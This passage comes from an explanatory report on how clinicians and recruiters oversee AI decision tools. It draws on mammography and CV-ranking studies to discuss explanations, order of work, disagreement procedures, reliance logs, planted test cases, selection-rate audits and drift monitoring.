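In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported that explanations increased it, and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions reported a benefit. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results, and one found no effect.

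Many of these studies are weak. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 as having a high risk of bias. Counting positive studies also gives an experiment with six people as much weight as one with forty.

The better studies show less benefit from heatmaps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was small enough to be due to chance, even though the heatmap reading again came last, when practice might have helped. In another study, 28 clinicians made breast cancer diagnoses with increasing amounts of explanation. They were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI. When 45 emergency physicians used AI with heatmaps to look for COVID-19 on real patients' X-rays,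 they did not change their diagnoses.

Ud Din and colleagues are more optimistic about similar cases, counterfactuals and explanations based on medical concepts, such as the shape of a mass. They argue that these make doctors compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a coloured area. That is plausible, and two studies of prostate MRI are consistent with it. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmap-type explanations poorly because the explanations located suspicious areas inaccurately. In the other, seven readers responded well to explanations based on concepts.

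But there is little evidence that these methods prevent over-reliance. The most rigorous study of counterfactuals had 118 participants, none of them medical experts, and measured outcomes such as trust and satisfaction. The two studies in which explanations improved safety came from the same research group and involved only 10 and 16 clinicians. In another study, comparisons with typical examples and ratings of medical features made six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. Ud Din and colleagues discuss that result alongside the failures of heatmaps, although it is evidence against the methods they prefer. The 220 physicians in the chest X-ray experiment also accepted most of the wrong advice when they had a typical example for comparison.

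Clinicians' opinions of explanations are not a reliable guide either. A study of 27 ophthalmologists found that they often overestimated how well they understood explanations. A hospital that asks its doctors only whether they like a tool's explanations could therefore buy a tool whose explanations they understand poorly.

### HR managers who felt better informed

The same gap appears in recruitment. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested explanations on 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated a candidate ranking screen from a real product's advertising. The top candidate had an A grade but a much lower skill match than some candidates ranked below, and nothing on the screen explained why.

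Every manager first judged this plain version. The researchers then randomly gave each manager a second version with one of three explanations: a list of important features, a "what if?" explanation of what would change the result, or a summary of the tool's general ranking criteria. The managers rated how clear, useful and trustworthy each version was. They also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements about it, such as "The data foundation is known".

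On average, all three explanations made the managers rate the screen slightly higher. Kalff and Simbeck also divided the managers by their scores on a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI, and the ratings improved significantly, in the statistical sense, only among those with medium or high scores. The next table shows how many of the five statements the managers judged correctly before and after the explanation appeared. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

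| Self-reported AI knowledge | Important features | "What if?" | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.73 → 2.17* |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20* |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35* | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04* |

None of the groups understood the plain screen well, since guessing among the three possible answers to each statement would give about 1.7 correct answers out of five. The gap between perceived and actual understanding was clearest among managers with medium AI knowledge. They rated the screen with ranking criteria about half a point higher on a five-point scale, but their correct answers fell from 2.68 to 2.20.

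The one large improvement is hard to interpret. Managers with high AI knowledge who later received the list of important features averaged only 1.98 correct answers on the plain screen, while the other two groups with high AI knowledge averaged 2.29 and 2.48 on the same screen. Kalff and Simbeck themselves doubt the low starting figure. Some of the rise to 3.35 may be a return to normal, though 3.35 is still the highest score in the table.

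The screen with an explanation always came second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the scores. An explanation can also change the right answer to a statement from "you can't tell" to yes or no, which may make the second test easier or harder. Comparing the explanations with each other is more reliable than comparing scores before and after, because everyone saw the screens in the same order and was randomly assigned an explanation. In that comparison, the list of important features did best and the ranking criteria did worst.

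The managers who rated their AI knowledge as high also did worse on the plain screen than those who rated it as low. Some may have been overconfident. An employer choosing someone to oversee a ranking tool would learn more from showing candidates for the role a real screen and asking what it shows than from a self-rating.

Kalff and Simbeck found that an explanation can improve a manager's opinion of a tool without improving their understanding of it. Their experiment does not show how that would affect who gets an interview, because they did not ask anyone to choose a candidate or correct a wrong ranking.

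### When checking becomes cheaper

One proposal would account for many of these results: an explanation helps only if it makes the tool's answer cheaper to check. In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters check a recommendation only when a mistake is likely enough. More exactly, checking is worth the effort when

chance of a mistake × cost of overlooking it > cost of checking

If a check takes 60 seconds, and a recruiter would spend up to 300 seconds to avoid missing a mistake, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 60 / 300, or 20%. An explanation that cut the check to 15 seconds would lower that threshold to 5%, so the recruiter would start checking a tool that is wrong 15% of the time.

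An explanation can also have the opposite effect. The recruiter would check every recommendation from a tool that is wrong 25% of the time. If a persuasive explanation convinced them that the chance of a mistake was only 10%, they would stop checking, even though the tool would be no more accurate and checking would take just as long.

A mark on a mammogram fits the proposal well, as long as the possible mistake is a false alarm. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the British experiment took nine seconds longer on images with four or more marks than on images with none. That is little more than two seconds per mark, and some of the difference may be because the heavily marked images were harder to read. The readers were also good at dismissing false marks.

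The mark doesn't make it easier to find a cancer the tool missed, and a heatmap can't highlight something that didn't affect the score. The proposal therefore predicts that marks will protect against commission errors but not omission errors, which is roughly what the British experiment found.

A wrong BI-RADS grade is harder to check than a false mark, because a heatmap shows where to look but not how suspicious the area is, which a radiologist needs to know to decide between grades 3 and 4. Among the 92 radiologists in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, those who could open a heatmap did so in 83% of cases, but they made about as many errors as the others. They opened the chart of features for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. People evidently prefer explanations that are quick to read, but such explanations don't necessarily make a recommendation easy to check.

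The study with six radiologists is the best evidence against the proposal. Its altered grades were also wrong by one category, and heatmaps shouldn't have made them much easier to check, yet the radiologists followed half as many when they had heatmaps. The heatmaps may have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the radiologists look again. Practice, or heatmaps that did not match the altered grades, could also explain the drop. Repeating the experiment with the order of the readings randomised would show how much of the benefit remains.

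The chest X-ray experiment shows that the proposal needs to be more specific. Boxes saved physicians time but did not help them reject wrong advice. A box around a shadow makes the shadow easier to find, but it does not help a physician tell pneumonia from fluid. To help people catch mistakes, an explanation has to make it easier to discover that the answer is wrong, and many explanations only make it easier to agree. One of the two small studies with a positive safety result did this by showing doctors the evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The doctors had more to read, but they did not have to find the opposing evidence themselves.

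Even an easy check works only if people use it when they need it. Ud Din and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### Checking the reason for a candidate's rank

A tool might rank a nurse fourth and give the reason "holds a current nursing licence and has eight years of intensive care experience". If the reason links to the relevant lines of the CV, as Zhao and Wei recommend, the recruiter can confirm both facts in a few seconds. Without links, the recruiter would have to search the CV and may not bother. Links would help recruiters notice when a tool credits candidates with qualifications they lack.

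Confirming that the stated facts are true doesn't show that they determined the nurse's rank. To find that out, someone has to remove them from the CV and have the tool score it again, which a recruiter with 50 candidates won't do for each one. The provider could run this test on a sample of CVs before selling the tool and publish how often removing the stated facts changed the score.

If the tool ranks a nurse fourth and cites a licence and ten years' experience, that reason doesn't show that the nurse belongs in fourth place, because the person in ninth may have the same qualifications. A list of reasons for the top five makes each choice easy to defend, but the recruiter still has to open more CVs to compare them with the people below. A better display would put the main requirements in a table for candidates on both sides of the cutoff, with links to the evidence and a mark where the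 CV doesn't mention a requirement. The recruiter could then spot a stronger candidate in ninth place without reading every CV in full.

This would not solve the problem of bias between equally good candidates, because a biased tool, like a biased recruiter, can give a true reason for each choice. Recruiters may even become less suspicious, because every check against the CV confirms the tool's reasons.

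Candidates below the cutoff are like cancers the tool didn't mark, because the recruiter has nothing to check. Most tools could make wrongly excluded candidates easier to find by recording why they excluded each person, for instance "no nursing licence found". Recruiters could easily disprove some of these reasons from the CV. If each reason took ten seconds to check, a recruiter could check a random sample of 100 excluded candidates in about 17 minutes.

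## Deciding when to look at the recommendation and what to do about disagreement

People can judge an explanation more easily when they already have an opinion about the case. Whether a radiologist or recruiter has formed an opinion depends partly on when the recommendation appears, which the hospital or employer can often choose. Oversight can change a result only when the person and the tool disagree, so it also requires a procedure for handling disagreement.

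### Five orders of work

| When the tool's answer appears | Expected benefit | Cost in time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the image or CV | Draws attention to likely problems straight away | Lowest, if the user trusts the tool | Anchoring on the answer and searching the rest too quickly |
| Beside the image or CV | Catches oversights while the user is still deciding | Little or none | Missing what the tool missed |
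| After the user records a first judgement | Gives the user an opinion to compare with the tool's | A second look, at least where the two differ | Clinging to a wrong first answer, or giving up a right one |
| After the tool and the user have each judged the case separately | Finds the most cancers | Saves a reading if the tool replaces a person, but adds discussions | Raising more false alarms, and rejecting the tool's correct flags in discussion |
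| Only on request | Avoids interruptions | Small | Not asking when confidently wrong |

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists judge mammograms that an AI has read first. Four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women, on which either an AI tool or another radiologist had already marked suspicious areas. They reached the right decision for 80.8% of breasts when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms, but only 20 of the 52 cases in which the first reader had missed a cancer.

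Researchers Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar would rather divide the work so that people and tools seldom judge the same thing, according to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes their three versions. The AI could gather a patient's history before the radiologist interprets the images, draft the report afterwards, or handle routine cases alone and leave difficult ones to doctors. In the third version, nobody could disagree with the AI about a routine case, so a hospital would have to be very sure which cases are routine.

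### Beside the image or as a separate reader

Brancato, Magni and colleagues compared two of these orders in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*. In Italy, 26 radiologists read 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. They first worked alone and then, at least 15 days later, with the marks and scores from Lunit's program on the screen. The researchers also simulated double reading by pairing each radiologist's unaided decisions with those of another radiologist or the program. They counted a breast as flagged if either had flagged it.

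| Way of reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| One radiologist with the AI beside the image | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Two radiologists, separately | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| One radiologist and the AI, separately | 91.8% | 83.0% |

Using the AI as a separate reader would find about two more of the 30 cancers than showing its output beside the image, but it would also wrongly flag about 24 more of the 270 healthy breasts. Both differences come largely from the rule for combining decisions, which flags a breast if either reader does. A screening programme would discuss cases where the readers disagree before recalling anyone, but the simulation left that step out.

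The AI helped weaker radiologists most. In the half with the lowest sensitivity, average sensitivity rose from 56.7% to 79.7% with the AI beside the image, and to 89.5% with the AI as a separate reader. In the other half, it rose from 81.8% to 89.2% and 94.1%, respectively. The researchers divided the radiologists by their unaided results, so some of the weaker group's improvement on the second reading may be a return to their usual level. Every radiologist worked without AI first, and none could see the women's earlier mammograms.

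*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found the opposite effect on sensitivity. AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 84% to 78% and raised their specificity from 67% to 85%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. In both experiments, the radiologists' sensitivity moved towards the tool's, which was higher than theirs in the Italian experiment and lower in this one. A hospital that shows the AI during reading should therefore expect the tool's threshold to affect how readily its radiologists recall women.

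### Making people judge first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before deciding, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

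When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion straight away picked the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. For people with a forcing function, those figures were 48% and 27%. People without any AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing functions removed only part of the harm. The forcing functions also made no detectable difference to accuracy across all the questions. The three designs did not differ detectably from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first choice to a button.

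Participants found the systems with forcing functions more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit most from the forcing functions, which suggests the extra effort puts others off. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

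Professionals have reacted differently to having to make their own judgement first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers beside the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The groups showed almost no difference on findings that needed urgent care.

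The second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They called the advice useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the first group. They also felt that it slowed them down more, though both groups averaged about three minutes per image. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a case they have just finished.

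Seeing the AI immediately brought little overall benefit either. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, the first group was right more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These are small differences between small groups and could be due to chance.

The vets rarely changed their answers, but the six radiologists in Pesapane's study switched from a correct first decision to an altered grade about a third of the time. They followed altered grades only slightly more often when they saw them before deciding. Recording a first judgement therefore does not by itself prevent a wrong revision, but it keeps the original answer so that someone can check whether the change was an improvement.

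Germany's safety net is a version that takes less of radiologists' time, because it interrupts them only when they have cleared an examination that the software rates as highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists saw an alert in 0.9% of the examinations in the AI group. The alerts they accepted led to 541 recalls, and more than a third of those women had cancer. An alert like this can't help when the software has missed the cancer too.

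### How radiologists treat the tool's flags

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and Lunit's program each assessed mammograms from about 55,000 women. If any of them flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it, now with access to the AI's findings, and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results of those discussions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

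| Who flagged the examination | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Two radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one colleague as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet the women they recalled because of the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those they recalled because of a colleague. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar pattern for invasive cancers alone, found in 13% of the first group and about 3% of the second.

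This suggests that the radiologists relied too little on the AI. If they had required equally strong evidence whoever raised the flag, the shares of recalled women who had cancer should have been more similar. The much higher share among recalled women flagged by the AI suggests that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on its flags, and so probably sent home some women with cancer. They also seem to have given little weight to the AI when it did not flag an examination. They recalled most of the women whom only the two radiologists had flagged, and about 39 in 40 of those recalled did not have cancer.

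But the AI could also have flagged a few obvious cancers and many images with nothing visible. Radiologists using the same standard for everyone would then recall few of these women and still find cancer in a high share of those they recalled. The trial's researchers accept that the AI may flag less obvious signs. They planned to count the interval cancers among women who were not recalled, which would show how many cancers the discussions had wrongly dismissed.

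The experiment by Sossavi and colleagues also suggests that radiologists judge AI readings more harshly than those of other radiologists. When a first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked but, according to the published counts, none that a radiologist had marked. When second readers were told whether the first reader was a person or an AI, they corrected an error in 19.1% of all readings, compared with 13.6% when they weren't told, so hiding the source is probably not a good solution.

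Radiologists sometimes have good reason to reject a correct flag. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's tool, using old examinations of 50,000 women from two London centres. Pairs of readers then settled the disagreements, which is called arbitration in Britain. They overruled the tool for 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. The researchers could check the tool's marks for 84 of these women, and for 36 of them every mark was in the wrong place. A reader who rejects a mark on a harmless spot has judged that mark correctly, even though the woman has cancer.

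These discussions also take time. In the London study, the number of ordinary readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimated a 40% saving in reading time, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, but their published counts imply a saving closer to a third. After arbitration, sensitivity and specificity were about the same as with two human readers.

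Adding the AI without removing a radiologist takes more work. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied this arrangement in 15,356 German women. The two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI software, Transpara, found ten more that both had missed. Adding it also led to 861 more consensus discussions and 149 more recalls. The software missed 13 of the cancers the radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

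### How lung radiologists questioned the tool

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists' everyday work in three departments of an American hospital, including over 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, radiologists formed their own judgement before opening the AI's result, and the two differed in most cases. None of the tools explained its answers.

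Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly used the AI's results. When the tool marked a spot they had not noted, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring layers of the CT scan, changed the contrast and checked older scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to the report. Radiologists who overruled the tool after such a check felt more confident in their diagnosis.

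The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. They spent less than three minutes on each case, and years of false alarms had convinced them that checking the marks wasn't worth the time. The pediatric radiologists, who estimated bone age, were enthusiastic about their tool but had little to check it against. They could only look again at the same hand X-ray and textbook pictures. The pictures showed bones at one-year age intervals, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months.

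Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on whether the tool helped with a real doubt, how much time radiologists had, and how much other evidence they could examine. They couldn't tell which department made better diagnoses because they did not have the patients' later outcomes. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a tool that flagged so much harmless tissue. But a hospital that relies on its staff to question a tool must give them the time and evidence to do it.

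### A procedure for disagreement

These studies suggest a procedure with four steps, though nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. **Look again.** The radiologist returns to the image and examines the disputed area in a new way, for example with a different contrast or beside an earlier mammogram. Looking at the same view again will probably produce the same answer.
2. **Name the evidence on each side.** "The mass is new since the last screening" is evidence that a colleague can check, while "it looks fine to me" is not. A high score is a reason to search harder, even if the radiologist can't see what caused it.
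3. **Ask a second person.** This person should form an opinion before hearing the other two. A department can't do this for every small difference, so Fogliato and colleagues suggest it for serious findings where the AI is very sure. A rule may be necessary, because the vets who had recorded a first judgement were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.
4. **Record the decision and the reason.** One sentence is usually enough, and it may matter later if a patient challenges the decision. The radiologist should also give a reason for changing an answer to match the tool's. If only overruling the tool requires a reason, busy people will find it easier to agree.

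Some disagreements will remain after all four steps, so the department needs a rule for who decides. The rule should reflect how much harm each mistake would do. An extra scan for a healthy woman usually does less harm than a missed cancer, so even a fairly small doubt may justify a recall.

### Applying it to a low-ranked candidate

Lebovitz and colleagues expect their findings to apply to human resources managers too, but none of these experiments tested recruiters. A recruiter who judged 200 CVs before seeing the ranking would lose most of the tool's benefit. Judging only 20 of them first would take an hour, at three minutes each.

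Suppose an employer wants a payroll manager and will interview five people. The recruiter reads 20 CVs with the ranks hidden and records which candidates deserve an interview. The recruiter then sees that the AI ranked one of these candidates 63rd.

The recruiter first rechecks the CV and the fields the tool extracted from it. The candidate's last job title was "wages supervisor", and the tool may not have classified this as payroll work. If the tool doesn't show the extracted fields, the recruiter can change the title to "payroll supervisor" in a copy of the CV and see whether the rank improves.

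Next, the recruiter names the evidence: the candidate ran monthly payroll for 400 employees for six years, but has never used the software listed in the advertisement. The recruiter checks the person in fifth place against the same requirements, because a good CV in 63rd place may be no better than the one it would replace. This comparison also guards against personal preference, which led some overseers in the European experiment to overrule the tool in favour of candidates of their own nationality. If the recruiter can't name a job requirement on which the lower-ranked candidate is stronger, there is little reason to change the order.

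A colleague or the hiring manager then reads both CVs without names or ranks and says which candidate they would interview. If they choose the candidate in 63rd place, the recruiter might record: "I am interviewing this candidate instead of number five because they have six years of payroll experience and number five has two. The tool doesn't seem to recognise 'wages'." The recruiter should also search the other applications for "wages", since the tool may have ranked other people too low for the same reason.

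## Checking over time whether oversight works

An employer or hospital can check whether its staff improve on an AI tool's recommendations by collecting a few hundred notes on why staff overruled the tool, along with what later happened in each case. The share of cases in which staff agree with the tool is easiest to collect, but it can't show whether their decisions are better than the tool's recommendations.

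### Why the agreement rate says little

If radiologists almost never override a tool, they may be approving its output without looking, but Sánchez points out that the tool may also be very accurate, the cases may be easy, or the workflow may give them no chance to disagree. Frequent overrides are just as ambiguous, because people who see too many alerts may dismiss them out of habit.

A change in the rate is hard to interpret too. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts. At each trust, four people qualified to report chest X-rays accepted or rejected an AI tool's findings on 18 images in each of ten sessions. Agreement with the tool stayed level at one trust, but at the other its fitted trend rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last. The readers there may have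 become too trusting, or they may have learned that the tool was usually right. The researchers, some of whom work for the platform's maker, could not tell which, because they had no correct answers to compare with.

### A log of 1,000 cases

A more useful log records the user's first judgement, the tool's recommendation and the final decision for every case. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording all three and counting changes for the worse as well as for the better. Somebody has to add the correct answer once it is known.

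Suppose a department logs 1,000 yes-or-no decisions in this way. In 900 of them, the user and the tool agree from the start, and the user keeps that answer. In the other 100 they disagree, so exactly one of them is right.

| First judgement and recommendation | Cases | User switched to the tool's answer | User kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right, tool wrong | 40 | 12 (30%, over-reliance) | 28 |
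| User wrong, tool right | 60 | 33 | 27 (45%, under-reliance) |

The tool led users to correct 33 mistakes and make 12 new ones, a net gain of 21 correct decisions. (The 12 are negative consultations, at a rate of 1.2% of all cases.)

The final decision matches the tool in 945 cases, or 94.5%, but very different behaviour could produce the same figure. Users switched 45 times. If 40 of those switches had been to wrong answers and five to right ones, the agreement rate would be the same, but the department would have made 35 fewer correct decisions than without the tool.

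The table also shows how much human checking adds. Accepting every recommendation would have corrected 60 mistakes and added 40, a net gain of 20. The users' net gain was 21. They caught 28 of the tool's errors but wrongly overruled it 27 times, so their checking added one correct decision per 1,000. That could still be worthwhile if the 28 errors they caught were missed cancers and the 27 wrong overrulings led to unnecessary recalls, so a hospital should keep separate tables for the two kinds of error.

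These percentages are rough because they are based on few disagreements. The true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, and the rate of under-reliance anywhere from 33% to 58%. The department can't yet conclude that its staff are more sceptical than trusting.

Researchers also calculate reliance in different ways. *Knowing About Knowing*, an experiment on people who overestimate their own competence, uses two measures that count only cases of initial disagreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them as follows, with the figures from the log added:

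relative AI reliance = 33 / (33 + 27) = 55%

relative self-reliance = 28 / (28 + 12) = 70%

An older definition counts every wrong decision that matches a wrong recommendation as over-reliance, even if the user had already made the same mistake alone. If the user and the tool were both wrong in 20 of the 900 cases where they agreed, over-reliance by this definition would be 32 out of 60, or 53%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older definition and ten the newer one. Twenty of the experiments tested lay people, so they offer little guidance on the rate to expect from professionals.

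### Why screening needs test cases

A log works well when disagreements are common and the correct answers arrive soon. In breast screening, a tool misses too few cancers for a log to give a precise estimate of how often a radiologist catches them. The tool with 90% sensitivity in the earlier example missed six cancers among 10,000 women, so collecting 30 such cases takes 50,000 examinations, or ten years' work for a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year. If the radiologist had found 12 of the 30, the estimated rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The provider would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

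Ten radiologists together would see 30 such cancers in a year, but the result would describe the department, not any individual radiologist. Some of the cancers would not be found for another two years. Even without AI, an audit of screening readers can take several years to collect enough data, according to *Look how far we have come*.

Test sets avoid this problem by putting many rare cases together. British screening readers must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which twice a year issues 60 mammograms with known answers, many of them difficult. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared 447 readers' scores with their real work over three years. Readers who found many cancers in their real work scored higher than those who found few and recalled many healthy women. Test sets may also help change habits. Chen, James and colleagues (2023),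 in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, report that readers recalled fewer women in the tests after practising on a set of harmless findings, though this is an improvement only if they still find the cancers.

To measure how much its radiologists rely on AI, a department needs a set of test cases that includes some the tool gets wrong. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a study funded by Lunit, ran an AI tool on 600 PERFORMS cases. Running the department's tool on the hospital's archive in the same way would identify cancers that it misses. The department could mix 30 of these with other cancers and healthy cases, then have each radiologist read a random half of the set with the tool and the rest without it.

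The main objection is that people behave differently in a test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured this difference in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, under invented names. The radiologists found out that a case was planted only if they tried to report it as abnormal. They missed 30% of the planted cancers.

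Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in everyday work. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of cancer in everyday work, since people who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and doubt what they see. The setting also changed, so the study can't show that rarity alone caused the difference. Whatever the cause, a test session can overstate how well radiologists perform at work.

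Evans and colleagues suggest planting cases in live work as a routine audit. This gives a more realistic measurement, but it takes up reading time, and somebody has to keep the invented patients out of the official records. Each radiologist in the study saw only seven or eight planted cases, too few to judge an individual. Staff may also resent being tested in secret, so a hospital should ask for their consent in advance, which the Boston radiologists had given. It should also plant only archive cases, because a false score on a real patient's mammogram could cause the kind of mistake the audit is meant to measure.

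An employer can plant an application that meets every requirement but uses an unusual job title, then see whether the recruiter finds it among the applications below the cutoff. Someone must remove the planted application before a hiring manager sets aside time for an interview. The exercise also tests only whether recruiters find applicants the employer has already decided are good.

### Comparing selection rates

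Employers can also compare how often recruiters shortlist applicants from different groups. Suppose recruiters shortlist 40 of 200 applicants from one group and 18 of 150 from another. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, and the ratio between them is 12 / 20, or 0.6. At the first group's rate, recruiters would have shortlisted 30 applicants from the second group. Mandatory bias audits use the same kind of ratio.

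A ratio of 0.6 is a good reason to investigate, but these numbers are barely large enough to rule out chance. If both groups had the same prospects, a gap this wide would appear about one time in 20. The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 1.

As with the Jobindex figures, a low ratio doesn't prove discrimination. Imagine that the applicants were competing for two kinds of job:

| Job | First group shortlisted | Second group shortlisted | Ratio |
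|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 32 of 100 (32%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.0 |
| Marketing | 8 of 100 (8%) | 10 of 125 (8%) | 1.0 |
| Both | 40 of 200 (20%) | 18 of 150 (12%) | 0.6 |

More of the second group applied for the marketing jobs, where selection rates were lower for every group. An employer should therefore calculate the ratio for each type of job as well as overall. A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out discrimination either, because a better-qualified group might deserve a higher selection rate.

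To see what the recruiters contributed, the employer can compare their shortlist with the same number of candidates from the top of the tool's ranking. If the tool's top 58 had contained 44 people from the first group and 14 from the second, its ratio would have been 0.42, and the recruiters would have narrowed the gap by raising the ratio to 0.6. If the tool's ratio had been 0.9, they would have widened the gap. The employer can then read the CVs of the people the recruiters added and removed, along with any reasons the recruiters recorded.

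This comparison can't show how much the ranking influenced the recruiters, who might have chosen a more balanced shortlist without it. The employer could find out by picking some vacancies at random and having recruiters draw up a shortlist before they see the ranking. If the software hides gender or ethnicity from recruiters, another member of staff will have to do the counting.

### When the tool or its surroundings change

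A tool's performance can change even when its software does not, because the patients, scanners or applicants have changed. This is called drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from 2023, when the researchers ran Google's mammography tool silently at two London screening services. The researchers had set its threshold using images from 2016. On the new images, the tool would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

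The tool still ranked women by risk well, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but its old threshold was now too low. Newer equipment may have been part of the reason. Among the older images, the tool's recall rate was 10.9% on a newer scanner model and 6.3% on its predecessor. After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, and the tool's recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7% and 10%.

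The share of cases a tool flags is a useful warning sign because it is available immediately, years before anyone can count missed cancers, but it varies a lot from week to week. If a service screens 250 women a week and the tool normally flags 6.5% of them, chance alone can produce from about 9 to 24 flags. A rise to 8% would mean about 20 flags a week, so staff would not notice it in a single week.

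A running total makes small, lasting changes easier to see. If a tool normally flags 10% of images, each flag adds 0.9 to the total and each unflagged image subtracts 0.1. The total hovers around zero while the rate stays at 10%, but climbs by 5 for every 100 images if the rate rises to 15%. Staff investigate when the total crosses a limit they set in advance.

Luis and colleagues used a more elaborate version, which allowed for patients' age and sex, to monitor two chest X-ray tools. It gave warnings about four types of finding, although neither tool had been updated. Some of the warnings may have been false alarms, because each chart had a 5% chance of one and the researchers ran many charts. They could check only one of the two trusts because the platform had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days, before anyone extracted it. Hospitals should therefore decide, before monitoring begins,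 how long to keep such records.

The best way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this with 200 interval cancers. The older version of Transpara gave 90 of them the top score of 10, and the newer one gave it to 89. The total barely changed, even though 23 cancers rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it. An employer can do the same with a fixed set of old applications, checking who moves across the cutoff whenever the provider changes its language model.

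### When the user's own skill changes

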